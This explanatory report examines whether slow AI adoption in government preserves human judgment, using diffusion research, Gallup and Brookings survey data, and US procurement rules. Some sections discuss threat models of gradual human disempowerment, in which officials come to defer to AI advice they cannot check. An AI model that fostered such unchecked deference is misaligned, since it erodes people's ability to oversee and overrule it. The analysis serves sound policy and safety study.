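# Slow technology adoption in government and whether it preserves human judgment against AI advice

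## What does it mean to say that slow government protects human judgment?

Governments usually adopt new technology later than private firms do. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, calls this the norm and expects the same with artificial intelligence (AI), at least in the US federal government. The causes include purchasing and security rules, old computer systems, a shortage of technical staff and weak rewards for trying something new. These are forms of inertia, which here means anything that slows change in an organisation, intentionally or not.

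A government that is slow to bring AI advice into its policy decisions may keep people in charge of those decisions for longer, so inertia, normally a fault, might be useful here. The danger is that officials might come to follow AI advice they cannot evaluate, because they would otherwise lose to rivals who follow it. Deference means following AI advice without independently judging that it is right, and it is forced when competition leaves officials no real choice.

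### The argument for forced deference

In its simplest form the argument has four premises.

1. On a growing range of official decisions, AI advice leads to better results than the officials' own judgment.
2. Officials cannot check the advice. They lack the time or the understanding to work out for themselves whether a given recommendation is right.
3. Governments, parties and armed forces that follow the advice do better than those that reject it or hold it up for human review.
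4. Those that fall behind pay for it, in lost elections, strained budgets or military defeat.

If all four hold, officials end up following advice they cannot evaluate, even if none of them wants to, because those who refuse lose office or influence to those who follow it.

Relying on AI advice threatens human judgment when officials cannot check it. An official who reads a recommendation, works through the reasons and agrees with them has judged for herself, however capable the system is. But in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any sudden takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that politicians would still formally decide but would look to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Human review of the systems might be too hard, or might itself depend on more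 AI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligent AI, describes a chief executive or commander who sees a system achieve what he wanted, cannot follow how, and has to accept it.

Officials who cannot check an AI's advice would most likely learn from its record whether it beats their own judgment. A finance ministry can compare last year's revenue forecast with last year's receipts without understanding the model that produced it, and *Keep the Future Human* predicts that the advice will be good "over and over again". But there is much less of a record for pension reform, whose results take decades to arrive, or for nuclear deterrence, where nobody sees what the other choice would have brought. On such questions it is also harder to tell whether a rival succeeded because of its AI. The argument is therefore stronger for forecasting and logistics than for a government's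 largest decisions.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives an early version of the premises about advantage and punishment. It predicts that companies and countries that resist delegating to AI will lose out to those that delegate. Kulveit and colleagues apply this to states, naming geopolitical competition and the lower long-run cost of AI administration as sources of pressure. They add an incentive that exists even without rivals. Some rulers will like that AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not build their own power bases or challenge orders out of conviction.

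These passages reason from incentives, and none documents a state that lost ground because its officials insisted on thinking for themselves. The analogy with firms is also loose, since a finance ministry has no rival that can take its customers. Competitive pressure may also be milder at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants in practice, contends that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. An official competing with such a team may need to consult AI, but she would not yet have to give up her own judgment.

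Deference is not always a loss, either. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) asks when it is rational to defer to a system that is more accurate than human experts. The paper develops a "total evidence" account, in which a person weighs the system's verdict along with the rest of the evidence, as opposed to preemptionism, in which the verdict replaces the person's own reasons. *Who's in Charge?* also separates deference from disempowerment. Adults sometimes hand authority to others by choice, and what matters is that they keep the capacity to sense, evaluate and respond. A minister who relies on the central bank's inflation forecast has given up very little if she knows why she trusts it and could stop tomorrow. Under forced deference, she could not stop without serious consequences.

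She may also absorb a model's political and moral leanings along with its facts. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites research that finds systematic leanings of this kind in widely used models, and warns that people who treat the output as neutral information may bring those leanings into their own decisions.

### Which premise slowness could block

Slow adoption in government could affect the premise about advantage. If no government follows AI advice, none can get ahead by following it, so the others face no pressure to do the same. Slow adoption does not affect the quality of the advice, which developers keep improving for other customers. It also does not help officials check the advice, and may leave them with less practice at checking it. Voters, lenders and foreign armies still punish governments that fail.

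That only works if the rivals are slow too, because a slow government among fast rivals falls behind. Purchasing rules that hold back a ministry do not bind the opposition party, which can use AI for its programme and its attacks the week a better model comes out. Nor do they bind lenders and investors, which are mostly private firms. Shared slowness seems most likely between rival armies, since they have bureaucracies of their own, but defence is where the US government has moved first. The Department of Defense holds most federal AI contracts, according to Vaintrob.

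### Use, adoption and deference

"Government adoption of AI" covers three different developments that people often treat as one, and inertia affects them very unevenly. An imaginary finance ministry can serve as the example.

At first the ministry lets its analysts use a chatbot. One asks it to summarise a paper on fuel duty, and another has it find the error in a spreadsheet. This is individual use, which can happen with or without permission. The official forecasting model and the chain of people who sign the budget stay the same.

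Some years later the ministry reaches institutional adoption, when it builds AI forecasts into the budget process. A contract now covers the system, the tax authority supplies it with data every month, and its revenue figure goes into the opening draft of the budget. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on research in digital government to argue that public bodies have to change their routines, structures, data practices and culture before AI works for them. Slow procurement and old databases hinder adoption most at this stage.

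Yet the ministry still uses its own judgment. Its economists run their own model beside the AI system, and when the two disagree by two percent, they write a memo explaining why. Sometimes the minister sides with the economists. Everett Rogers, the sociologist who did most to establish the study of how innovations spread, defined adoption as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available", according to an EBSCO reference entry. A ministry can make full use of an AI forecast in this sense and still challenge its results every spring.

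Suppose the AI forecast has been more accurate than the ministry's in nine years out of ten, and the ministry stops questioning it. The memo gets shorter, and one year nobody writes it. The economist who maintained the old model retires and is not replaced. The minister signs what the system produces, and would have trouble explaining a different number to parliament or to bond investors who use similar systems. By the end, the ministry has to defer to the system. *The social consequences of AI delegation* describes how such supervision can become a rubber stamp in high-pressure or high-volume work, with the machine supplying the framing, the alternatives and the default recommendation.

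The last step, when the memo disappeared, needed no contract, security approval or new software, so the rules that had delayed the forecasting system for years did not apply. By then, inertia may even help keep the system in place, because a ministry that finds it hard to install a system will also find it hard to remove one.

A ministry can also defer to AI before adopting it. If an analyst pastes a chatbot's estimate into a briefing and the minister acts on it, the ministry has already deferred on that decision.

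### What inertia could do to the curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time, and its graph is usually shaped like a stretched S. Rogers made this curve famous in *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962. As *Dissemination and Implementation Science for Public Health Professionals* summarises him, a few innovators and early adopters take up the technology slowly, then the curve climbs steeply as the majority follows and levels off as the last group adopts it. Rogers, Medina and colleagues (2005) write in *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Diffusion of Innovations* that a technology reaches critical mass when enough people have adopted it for further spread to sustain itself, after which it is difficult or impossible to stop. This happened with the telephone, which was useless to its first owner but became more useful with each new one.

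The economist Zvi Griliches had already found a way to compare such curves. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how American farmers switched to a new kind of seed, and described the differences between regions by the curve's origin (when it starts), slope (how steeply it climbs) and ceiling (where it levels off). Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, gives figures for all three. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage under hybrid seed in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Where acceptance was quick, the share rose from 12 to 88 percent in about four years; where it was half as fast, this took about eight. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was close to 100 percent, while the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent.

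Inertia in government could change any of the three.

- It could start the curve later. The finance ministry brings in AI forecasts in 2034 instead of 2028, and from there everything goes as it would have gone.
- It could make the curve less steep. The ministry goes one tax at a time, and the change takes fifteen years where a firm would need four.
- It could lower the ceiling. AI forecasts cover tax receipts and debt interest, and the choice of which programmes to cut stays with people for good.

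Only the lower ceiling gives lasting room for human judgment. If the ministry starts late or adopts gradually, it reaches the same level some years later. The delay may still be worthwhile, particularly if someone uses it to write rules that keep certain decisions in human hands, but in that case the rules lower the ceiling and the delay only gives time to write them. Whether waiting still helps while AI keeps improving is a harder question, and answering it takes some mathematics.

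Griliches's explanations support the hopeful view less than his curves do. Southern farmers adopted hybrid corn late largely because nobody had bred good hybrids for their region until the mid-1940s. Some of the delay in government looks similar and ends when suppliers adapt the product. Vaintrob notes, for example, that in January 2025 OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that US agencies can run in their existing cloud systems. Adoption reached only a low ceiling in the western plains because hybrid seed was unprofitable there, except on the better land or under irrigation, not because farmers were stubborn. Griliches also warned that a ceiling is not constant and that better hybrids would move it. If AI adoption has a ceiling because the advice is too poor for some decisions, that ceiling will presumably rise as the advice improves, so a lasting ceiling would need a basis other than quality.

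The measure of adoption also matters. Griliches counted acres of hybrid corn, and almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed on the first try. Counting officials who have a chatbot account would overstate adoption, much as counting farmers who had bought one bag of seed would have. Narayanan, a computer scientist, reports that in the early years of generative AI some 40 percent of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. For human judgment, the relevant measure is the share of decisions that AI advice influences and how many of those decisions officials still think through.

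### Protection or postponement

Inertia can protect human judgment even if the bureaucracy behind it is not admirable. The interviews in *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) support a modest version of this claim. Eight participants said AI adoption was slowed by caution, uneven technical skills, approval processes that lag far behind the technology, and memories of earlier digital failures. The study concludes that this inertia helped manage risk because it favoured careful trials over rapid scaling. Late adopters can also learn from others where a system fails. And if organisations everywhere are slow to adopt AI for consequential uses, the competitive pressure to defer to it will also build slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* holds that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas, and that disruptive technologies may need changes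 in organisations, norms and laws before they spread widely. However, the interviews are weaker support than they appear, because organisations with a charitable or public mission do not face military enemies or elections.

The opposing view is that slow adoption makes eventual adoption riskier. Vaintrob expects the pressure to automate to keep rising while agencies delay, until a crisis or a conspicuous failure makes them adopt AI in a hurry. They would then have less time for testing and security, few staff who understand the systems, and less bargaining power against a handful of large suppliers. The systems would also be more capable and more dangerous to deploy untested. Officials who first encounter AI advice in an emergency have no experience of when it goes wrong, so late, hurried adoption could lead to more deference than early, gradual adoption. In the meantime, slow adoption also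 preserves some bad human judgment. *The social consequences of AI delegation* stresses that AI advice can improve poor decisions, and whether the advice does harm depends on what it is compared with.

Vaintrob lists ways hasty adoption could backfire, including unsafe deployment and openings for people who want to subvert government decisions. She grants that even steady adoption might dull officials' sense of the risks, and she does not conclude that governments should hurry. Xavier proposes rules that tighten when predefined warning signs appear, rejecting both passive waiting and uncritical acceleration, but he has not tested the scheme.

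The two sides disagree mainly about what happens during the delay. Slowness could be worthwhile if governments use the time to train staff, test systems and settle which decisions people must make, but if they carry on as before, they will only have started later. Vaintrob also observes that no single lever sets the rate of adoption across the US federal government. The slowness comes from inertia, so no one can direct it at the decisions where human judgment matters most. It can hold up a carefully tested forecasting system for years while an analyst in the same office asks a chatbot the same question on her phone.

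## How far behind the private sector are governments?

Governments have sometimes adopted new technology early. The US Census Bureau used Herman Hollerith's tabulator in 1890, and in March 1951 it signed a contract for UNIVAC I, which the Census Bureau's *UNIVAC I* calls the first successful civilian computer. The bureau used it for part of the 1950 population census, then for the whole 1954 economic census and several monthly surveys. According to the Census Bureau's *Digital Debut* (2017), no civilian institution began using computers earlier.

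UNIVAC suited census work because weighting and sampling a survey takes long runs of repetitive arithmetic, and a census bureau does more of this than almost any firm. An agency with a clear need and a machine that met it could adopt the technology before businesses did, so governments do not inevitably lag behind the private sector.

The early lead was gone by 1980. In December of that year, only 2 percent of the federal government's large and medium-sized computers used technology from 1975 or later, according to GAO's *Continued Use of Costly, Outmoded Computers in Federal Agencies Can Be Avoided* (1980). GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. It remarked soon afterwards that the finding had made headlines about a government "loaded with dinosaurs".

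GAO blamed management for the old machines. Agencies had not recognised what the old equipment cost them, managers knew too little about computers, and nobody had issued guidance on when to replace equipment. Technical difficulty does not explain the delay, because newer machines of similar capacity could have run the existing software without significant changes. Congress had already tried to fix federal computing with the Brooks Act of 1965, which followed about 100 critical audit reports. GAO's *Achieving Greater Economies in Data Processing in Federal Government* found that problems persisted in every area of federal computing despite the Act.

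The 2 percent figure describes the age of the government's own machines, so it is only indirect evidence of a lag behind firms. These agencies already had computers but were slow to replace them. A government that adopts AI early could therefore still fall behind, especially when suppliers release better models every few months.

### How many public employees use AI

The best recent comparison of the two sectors comes from the polling company Gallup, which regularly asks US employees about AI at work. Makridis gives the results for the fourth quarter of 2025 in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*.

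| Share of US employees, fourth quarter of 2025 | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use AI daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
| Use AI less often than that | 22% | 16% |
| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |
| *In organisations that have adopted AI:* | | |
| Frequent use where managers support it strongly | 65% | 80% |
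| Frequent use where managers give little support | 37% | 44% |
| Any use where managers support it strongly | 88% | 94% |
| Any use where managers give little support | 78% | 76% |

AI use of any frequency in the public sector rose from 17 percent in mid-2023 to 28 percent in mid-2024. The trade outlet Smart Cities Dive reports that frequent use doubled over the same period, from 10 percent in 2023. Makridis suggests that the tools themselves explain much of this growth. Chatbots are cheap and need little training or technical support, so a federal analyst can draft a report with one even if her agency has no AI programme.

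"A few times a year" is a low threshold, though, which someone who asked a chatbot for help three times in a year would meet. About half of the public employees who use AI use it only occasionally, compared with roughly two in five of the private employees who use it.

Managers' support seems to matter more for how often people use AI than for whether they use it. In public bodies that have adopted AI, frequent use is 28 points higher where managers strongly support using AI, but any use is only 10 points higher. This is a correlation, and managers may simply be more supportive where the work suits the tools. Even where support is high, public employees trail private ones by 15 points in frequent use, compared with 7 points where it is low. Something other than their immediate managers' attitudes is holding them back, perhaps the available tools or the kind of work.

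The difference in strategy is 16 points, much larger than the difference in use. Of these measures, strategy is the closest to institutional adoption, but it records what employees have noticed, and an agency may have a strategy that few of its staff have read.

None of the levels should be given much weight. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 46 percent of all US employees used AI at all in that same quarter. That is higher than the figure for either sector, so the comparison by sector must use a different base from the overall figure. Given that uncertainty, government's two-point lead is too small to be reliable.

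### Why office jobs flatter government

Governments employ proportionately more office workers than firms do, as Makridis acknowledges, and office workers use AI more. Kemp, in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, divides employees by whether their job could reasonably be done remotely, which mostly separates desk jobs from the rest. In late 2025, 66 percent of employees in remote-capable jobs used AI at least a few times a year, and 40 percent used it frequently. Among other employees, the figures were 32 and 17 percent.

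If AI use depended only on the type of job, at Kemp's rates, each extra ten points in the share of desk jobs would add 3.4 points to a sector's overall use, since the rates for desk jobs and other jobs differ by 34 points. A public sector with six points more desk jobs than the private sector would then show a two-point lead even if its staff were no keener on AI than anyone else.

If the share of desk jobs were fifteen points higher in the public sector (an invented figure, for illustration), we would expect that sector to lead by about five points in any use and by three or four in frequent use. It actually leads by two points in any use and trails by four in frequent use. On that assumption, public employees are behind people who do similar work in firms, and the gap in frequent use between the two groups is closer to seven or eight points than four.

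Comparing government with particular industries avoids some of this problem. Kemp puts the rate of any use at 64 percent in finance and 62 percent in professional services. Government and public policy is at about 41 to 43 percent, as are manufacturing and healthcare. Retail, at 33 percent, pulls the private average down, but a finance ministry faces pressure from banks and bond investors and hardly any from retailers. Government is more than 20 points behind finance.

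AI use varies widely within the public sector. The Hoover Institution surveyed more than a thousand state and local employees in twelve US states, apparently in 2024, and found that a quarter used generative AI for work. The share was 71 percent among university staff and 60 percent among faculty, but ranged from zero to 13 percent in the courts, social work, prisons and police. An average across the public sector may therefore be a poor guide to AI use among the officials who prepare budgets or advise on policy. Employees in more senior positions had the highest rates of use, so AI is closer to important decisions than one would expect from the average.

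Hoover compared its result with a figure of two-thirds for private-sector workers in early 2024, but the surveys probably measured different things. If they were comparable, a very large gap would have closed within two years, and Gallup found only 41 percent of private employees using AI at the end of 2025. Gallup's public-sector figure for mid-2024, 28 percent, is close to Hoover's.

### More recent figures

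AI use has kept rising in 2026, but Gallup's later reports do not separate public and private employees. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 52 percent of employees used AI at all in the second quarter, and that the share who say their organisation has integrated AI tools rose from 41 to 47 percent in one quarter. By August, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* put any use at 53 percent, frequent use at 32 percent and integration at 49 percent. Integration was at 38 percent in late 2025 and had grown faster than individual use since then. If firms account for most of that growth, the gap in integration between the sectors may have widened.

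In Gallup's August results, daily use reached 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services, and ranged from 8 to 17 percent in the other seven industries. If Gallup kept the industry categories it used in 2025, government is among those seven, and its daily use is at most 17 percent, little more than half the rate in finance.

Government workers also report saving less time with generative AI than workers in some private industries. Poleg's *Where Generative AI Saves Time, by Industry* charts survey data to the second quarter of 2026, in which people in finance, information and professional services say it saves them 3 to 4 percent of their working hours, compared with around 1 percent in public administration. People are poor judges of how much time they save. The samples for single industries are also small, so Poleg averages three quarters and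 trusts only the rough order. Still, a threefold difference is consistent with a workforce in which many people have tried AI but fewer have built their work around it.

### What the federal inventories count

Surveys of employees reveal little about official systems. The main US source on those systems is the set of AI inventories that federal agencies have had to compile since a 2020 executive order. Each entry is a "use case", meaning one application of AI, such as a model that helps process benefit claims.

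Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 710 AI use cases in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. The number of agencies reporting rose from 21 to 41. Among the entries that give a stage of development, nearly 60 percent were pilots or at an earlier stage. If the same held for the rest, fewer than 1,500 of the 3,600 would be in regular use.

Five large agencies supplied over half of all use cases in each of the three years. Large agencies, those with more than 15,000 staff, accounted for 76 percent of use cases in 2025, up from 69 percent in 2024. On average, a large agency reported 211 use cases, a midsize one 48 and a small one five. Small agencies have begun to experiment, but the gap between them and the large agencies is growing. Different missions explain some of this gap, and differences in money and staff probably do too.

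Brookings interprets the pilots as a sign of rapid growth, and a sudden rush of new projects would include many unfinished ones. The pilots could also mean that agencies cannot get AI into service. Finding out would require following the 2023 pilots to see how many are now in use, but the consolidated lists for 2023 and 2024 left out the identification numbers needed to do this. Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 use cases between 2024 and 2025, by agency and name.

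One hint that agencies find it hard to move systems from prototype to full use is who builds them. Where agencies report this, projects not yet in service are split about evenly between in-house work and contractors, but contractors had a part in 72 percent of systems in full use. Agencies may be able to build a prototype themselves but then have to go through purchasing to hire a supplier who can put it into operation. Brookings notes that the pattern would look the same if agencies had recently become better at building their own systems.

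A count of use cases also doesn't measure how much AI a government uses. A chatbot open to a whole department and a tool for a team of four can each count as one entry. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally several times, and some listed the same tool once for each office that had it. The White House budget office clarified its reporting instructions in both 2024 and 2025, so part of the growth comes from better record-keeping.

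The largest omission from the inventories, which are the best record of federal AI, is defence. The Department of Defense and certain intelligence agencies do not have to report, and other agencies may leave out national security and research uses. The Department of Defense holds most federal AI contracts. Armed forces also face the most direct competition from rivals, so the inventories are least informative about the case where people seem most likely to be forced to defer to AI.

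The count also doesn't measure whether officials follow the advice. The closest proxy is the label "high-impact", which since 2025 has applied when an AI output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies gave it to 445 use cases in 2025, or 12.3 percent. In 2024 they flagged 351 under a broader test, which covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes.

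Offices apply the "high-impact" label inconsistently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement labelled a system high-impact only if its output was the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection also applied the label to systems whose output was not the principal basis, while noting that staff did not rely on the output alone. Agencies downgraded 32 use cases between 2024 and 2025, more than half of them because they judged that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

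An AI score is the principal basis for a decision if a busy official approves whatever it suggests, but not if she reads the file and treats the score as one consideration, even though the software and written procedure are the same. Each office judges this for the systems it runs, and many entries also lack required information about safeguards. The figure of 445 could be far from the number of systems that officials actually defer to.

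### Other countries

The lag varies considerably between countries. ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. The research firm Public First produced it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored it.

Castro (2026) reports in *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* that more than 70 percent of those public servants use AI, but only 18 percent think that governments use it effectively. The index classes Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India as advanced adopters, where everyday use is common and leaders back it. The United States, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Brazil are uneven adopters, with gaps in infrastructure or guidance. In Germany, France and Japan, AI use remains largely limited or specialist. Wealth does not explain this order, since India ranks above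 Germany. Political leadership and official guidance may explain more of it, and governments can change both fairly quickly.

The index has limits beyond its sponsor. It scores conditions for adoption, and one of its five dimensions is public servants' enthusiasm for AI, so a country with wary officials would lose points even if they used AI every day. It also doesn't compare public servants with private employees, so although it can rank governments, it cannot measure how far any of them trails business. The 70 percent figure is far above Gallup's 43 percent for the US public sector, but differences in who answered and what they were asked could account for much of the gap.

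Earlier British evidence suggests that use also spread there through workers' own initiative. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024) surveyed 938 people working in education, health, social work and the emergency services. It found that 45 percent were aware of generative AI usage, at a time when, according to the study, anyone could decide to try it in their daily work.

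### The gap between staff and institutions

Private firms also have a gap between individual use and institutional adoption. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, 19.8 percent of all US firms, and 33.9 percent of those in finance and insurance, used AI as of early May 2026. Gallup found that about half of employees used it that spring. Both figures can be right because the Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, while most bank employees work for large organisations, which are more likely to have adopted AI.

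Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) adds that the bureau has begun to ask about fifteen specific functions, and about training and changes to workflow. Answers to those questions would describe institutional adoption much better than a list of projects does. Subtracting the federal figures from the private ones would be meaningless, because the survey counts firms and the federal inventories count projects.

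The evidence for an institutional lag in the United States is therefore indirect. Far fewer public employees than private ones know of an AI strategy, and most federal projects whose status is known are not yet in service. According to Makridis, fewer than 0.3 percent of public-sector job advertisements concern AI, compared with just under 2 percent across the economy. Together, these signs make it likely that governments are well behind firms in building AI into official procedures, but they do not show how many years behind. The public sector has nearly caught up in individual use, though, at least by the loosest measure.

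Staff have meanwhile adopted generative AI faster than their organisations have set rules for it. In Hoover's survey, 9 percent of state and local employees said their organisation had no formal policy on generative AI, and another 51 percent did not know whether it had one.

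## How do buying, security and budget rules slow adoption?

A federal analyst can try a chatbot in a minute. To build AI into its official work, her agency has to find money in the budget, buy the system and approve its security, each under its own rules. These rules explain some of the gap between individual use and institutional adoption, but not all of it, because large companies also have budgets, contracts and security reviews.

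### A purchase from request to use

Suppose a US agency decides in April 2026 to get an AI system to forecast tax receipts. It has no spare money, so it starts with a budget request. The federal budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, according to Brookings, so the money would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest. So the agency has to predict in 2026 what AI will be able to do and what it will cost more than a year later.

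The next step is to award a contract, and most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main buying rules. Staff study the market, define what they need and publish a solicitation, which invites companies to make offers. They then compare the offers, negotiate and award the contract. In interviews for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported that a contract under these rules can take two years to award. They cited market research requirements and an approval process that can take up to a year. A company that loses may protest the award. GAO hears many of these protests, and federal law gives it 100 days to decide.

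The system also needs security approval. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services for the whole government. An agency can rely on the existing review if it chooses an approved product, but approving a new one may take a long time. The investigative newsroom ProPublica found that Microsoft spent five years seeking approval for one major cloud product. The agency's own officials must also grant an authorization to operate before anyone may use the system, and how long this takes varies by agency and system.

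The Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits the burden of government forms and surveys, may add another delay. An agency that wants to ask taxpayers how well an AI service works may first have to collect public comments and get approval from the White House budget office. Brookings estimates that this takes six to nine months.

If the agency picks a cloud service that FedRAMP has already approved but is unlucky at every other stage, its calendar looks like this.

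| Date | Stage | Faster route |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Budget request | Use existing money or a central fund |
| October 2027 | Money arrives and the purchase begins | Do the market research while waiting |
| October 2029 | Contract award | Order from an existing contract |
| January 2030 | Decision on a protest | No delay if nobody protests |
| Later in 2030 | Authorization to operate | Prepare the security evidence early |
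| Six to nine months more | Approval to survey the public | Apply earlier, or do without the survey |

Few purchases would go this badly. VA leaders said a contract can take two years, and the average would be lower. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, reading 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. It chose the acquisitions for variety, so they do not represent federal purchasing as a whole.

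Agencies can avoid the budget cycle by applying to the central Technology Modernization Fund, which has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies and put $51 million into AI projects. But applicants have to write detailed multi-year plans, and the fund generally expects them to repay the money from later savings or budgets. Brookings reports that the fund's legal authority also lapsed for two months before Congress renewed it, so agencies that use it to avoid an uncertain budget may still face uncertain funding.

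### How fast the product changes

AI models change much faster than agencies can buy them. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 held the top position for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, however, the leading model changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, around 15 models would take the lead while an agency spent two years awarding a contract, and about 26 would do so in the three and a half years between the imaginary agency's budget request and its contract.

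These counts exaggerate how much an agency misses, because Epoch AI treats any increase in score as a change of leader, and some of the differences are within the margin of error. The improvement is clear over a somewhat longer period. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index (confidence interval 147 to 156), and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161 (158 to 170). The intervals do not overlap, so even an agency that spent only those eight and a half months on internal approval would have missed a real improvement.

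Officials at all five agencies where GAO held interviews said traditional purchasing schedules fit AI poorly. Staff on the US Army's Project Linchpin, which is building shared infrastructure for military AI, described the usual approach as five years of development followed by operation and maintenance. This suits a vehicle that will change little for decades. The VA leaders said that at the current pace agencies were no longer buying innovation.

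Adopting technology quickly also carries a risk. One senior official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, compared today's AI suppliers to the search engines of the early 2000s. An agency that had committed to AltaVista would have regretted it once Google took over.

An agency doesn't need a new contract every time the leading model changes. Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for services, which a supplier can improve under the same contract. Security approval is less flexible because an authorization to operate rests on an assessment at one point in time, and Brookings notes that major changes typically trigger another assessment. Even so, the longest delays come before the system first goes into use.

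Purchasing rules mostly delay the start of adoption. They do not obviously lower the level it finally reaches, which Griliches called the ceiling in his work on hybrid corn, because a budget or contract rule affects when a forecasting system arrives and does not reserve any part of the forecast for people. Once the system is in place, its advice may improve every few months with no further purchase.

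### What the rules are for

Each of these rules has a purpose most people would support. The budget process lets Congress control public money. Open competition makes it harder for officials to hand contracts to friends and gives companies a fair chance to win them. Security reviews protect tax and medical records from foreign intelligence services and criminals.

Some of the acquisitions that GAO studied show that buying quickly has drawbacks. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help local communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one. Its terms did not let FEMA require the supplier to run tests after the award that would help improve the system. FEMA has since retired the project.

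The Department of Defense had a similar experience with Maven, which uses AI to find possible targets in satellite and aerial images. To get the technology quickly, the department funded it without well-defined requirements. Officials later found they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliverables because the contracts had not specified them. They are now adding performance measures to the follow-on contracts.

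A careful buyer can also refuse a bad deal. Suppliers offered the Army targeting software for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licensing the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for cheaper terms.

Some of the delay occurs because agencies lack people who can apply the rules well. Staff on a VA project to speed up benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security reported delays because they could not get enough time from data scientists and cybersecurity experts. Agencies could shorten these delays by hiring more technical experts, without relaxing any rule.

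A government can spend a long time buying an AI system without settling when an official should overrule it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and classifies 77 percent of their provisions as standard boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent address transparency, 3 percent cybersecurity, and 2.4 percent fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more. These are state contracts, and federal guidance since April 2025 has called for more on testing and data.

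### What happens when buyers have more freedom

If strict rules mainly prevent corruption, governments that relax them should expect more of it. *Active and passive waste in government spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) compared what Italian public bodies paid for equivalent standardised goods, and suggests that corruption caused a fairly small part of the waste. Active waste, such as that caused by a bribe, benefits the official who makes the decision. Passive waste benefits nobody in the office, and can come from a lack of skill or from rules so burdensome that the buyer gives up looking for a better price.

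Prices alone cannot separate corruption from carelessness, since an overpriced chair costs the same either way. The study used the arrival of Consip, a national purchasing agency that gave public bodies an alternative to their usual suppliers. An official taking bribes from a supplier would have reason to avoid Consip, while one who bought badly would have reason to use it. If the bodies with the highest costs were also the most likely to switch, their high costs were probably passive waste, the careless kind. Bandiera and her co-authors estimated that passive waste made up 83 percent of total waste.

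The price a public body paid also depended on how it was governed. In the working-paper version of *Active and passive waste in government spending*, the central administration paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous agencies, with local government in between. Italian buyers would have spent 21 percent less if they had all matched the prices at the cheapest tenth of the range, according to a summary in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020).

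This supports giving buyers more freedom, but only up to a point. Semi-autonomous agencies differ from ministries in other ways besides independence, and may have better managers. Corruption might also be low because the rules work, in which case relaxing them would increase it. And the goods were standardised, so anyone could compare their prices. An AI forecasting system has no obvious market price, which makes it easier for careless or corrupt buyers to overpay.

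Decarolis and his co-authors studied more complex purchases, namely US federal contracts for services and construction work at 96 bureaus in 23 agencies from 2010 to 2015. They measured a bureau's competence by how its employees rated the quality of their unit's work. Competent bureaus take on harder contracts, so a simple comparison of their results would mislead. For example, NASA, one of the two most competent agencies on this measure, had longer delays and larger cost overruns than the VA, one of the two least competent.

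To get around this, Decarolis and colleagues used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff. Such deaths are close to random and disrupt a well-run office less than a badly run one, so they change an office's competence for reasons unrelated to how difficult its contracts are. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in competence reduces delays by 23 percent and cost overruns by 29 percent, and halves the number of renegotiations. If every bureau were as competent as one at the 90th percentile, a NASA research centre, overruns would fall by about $2.6 billion a year.

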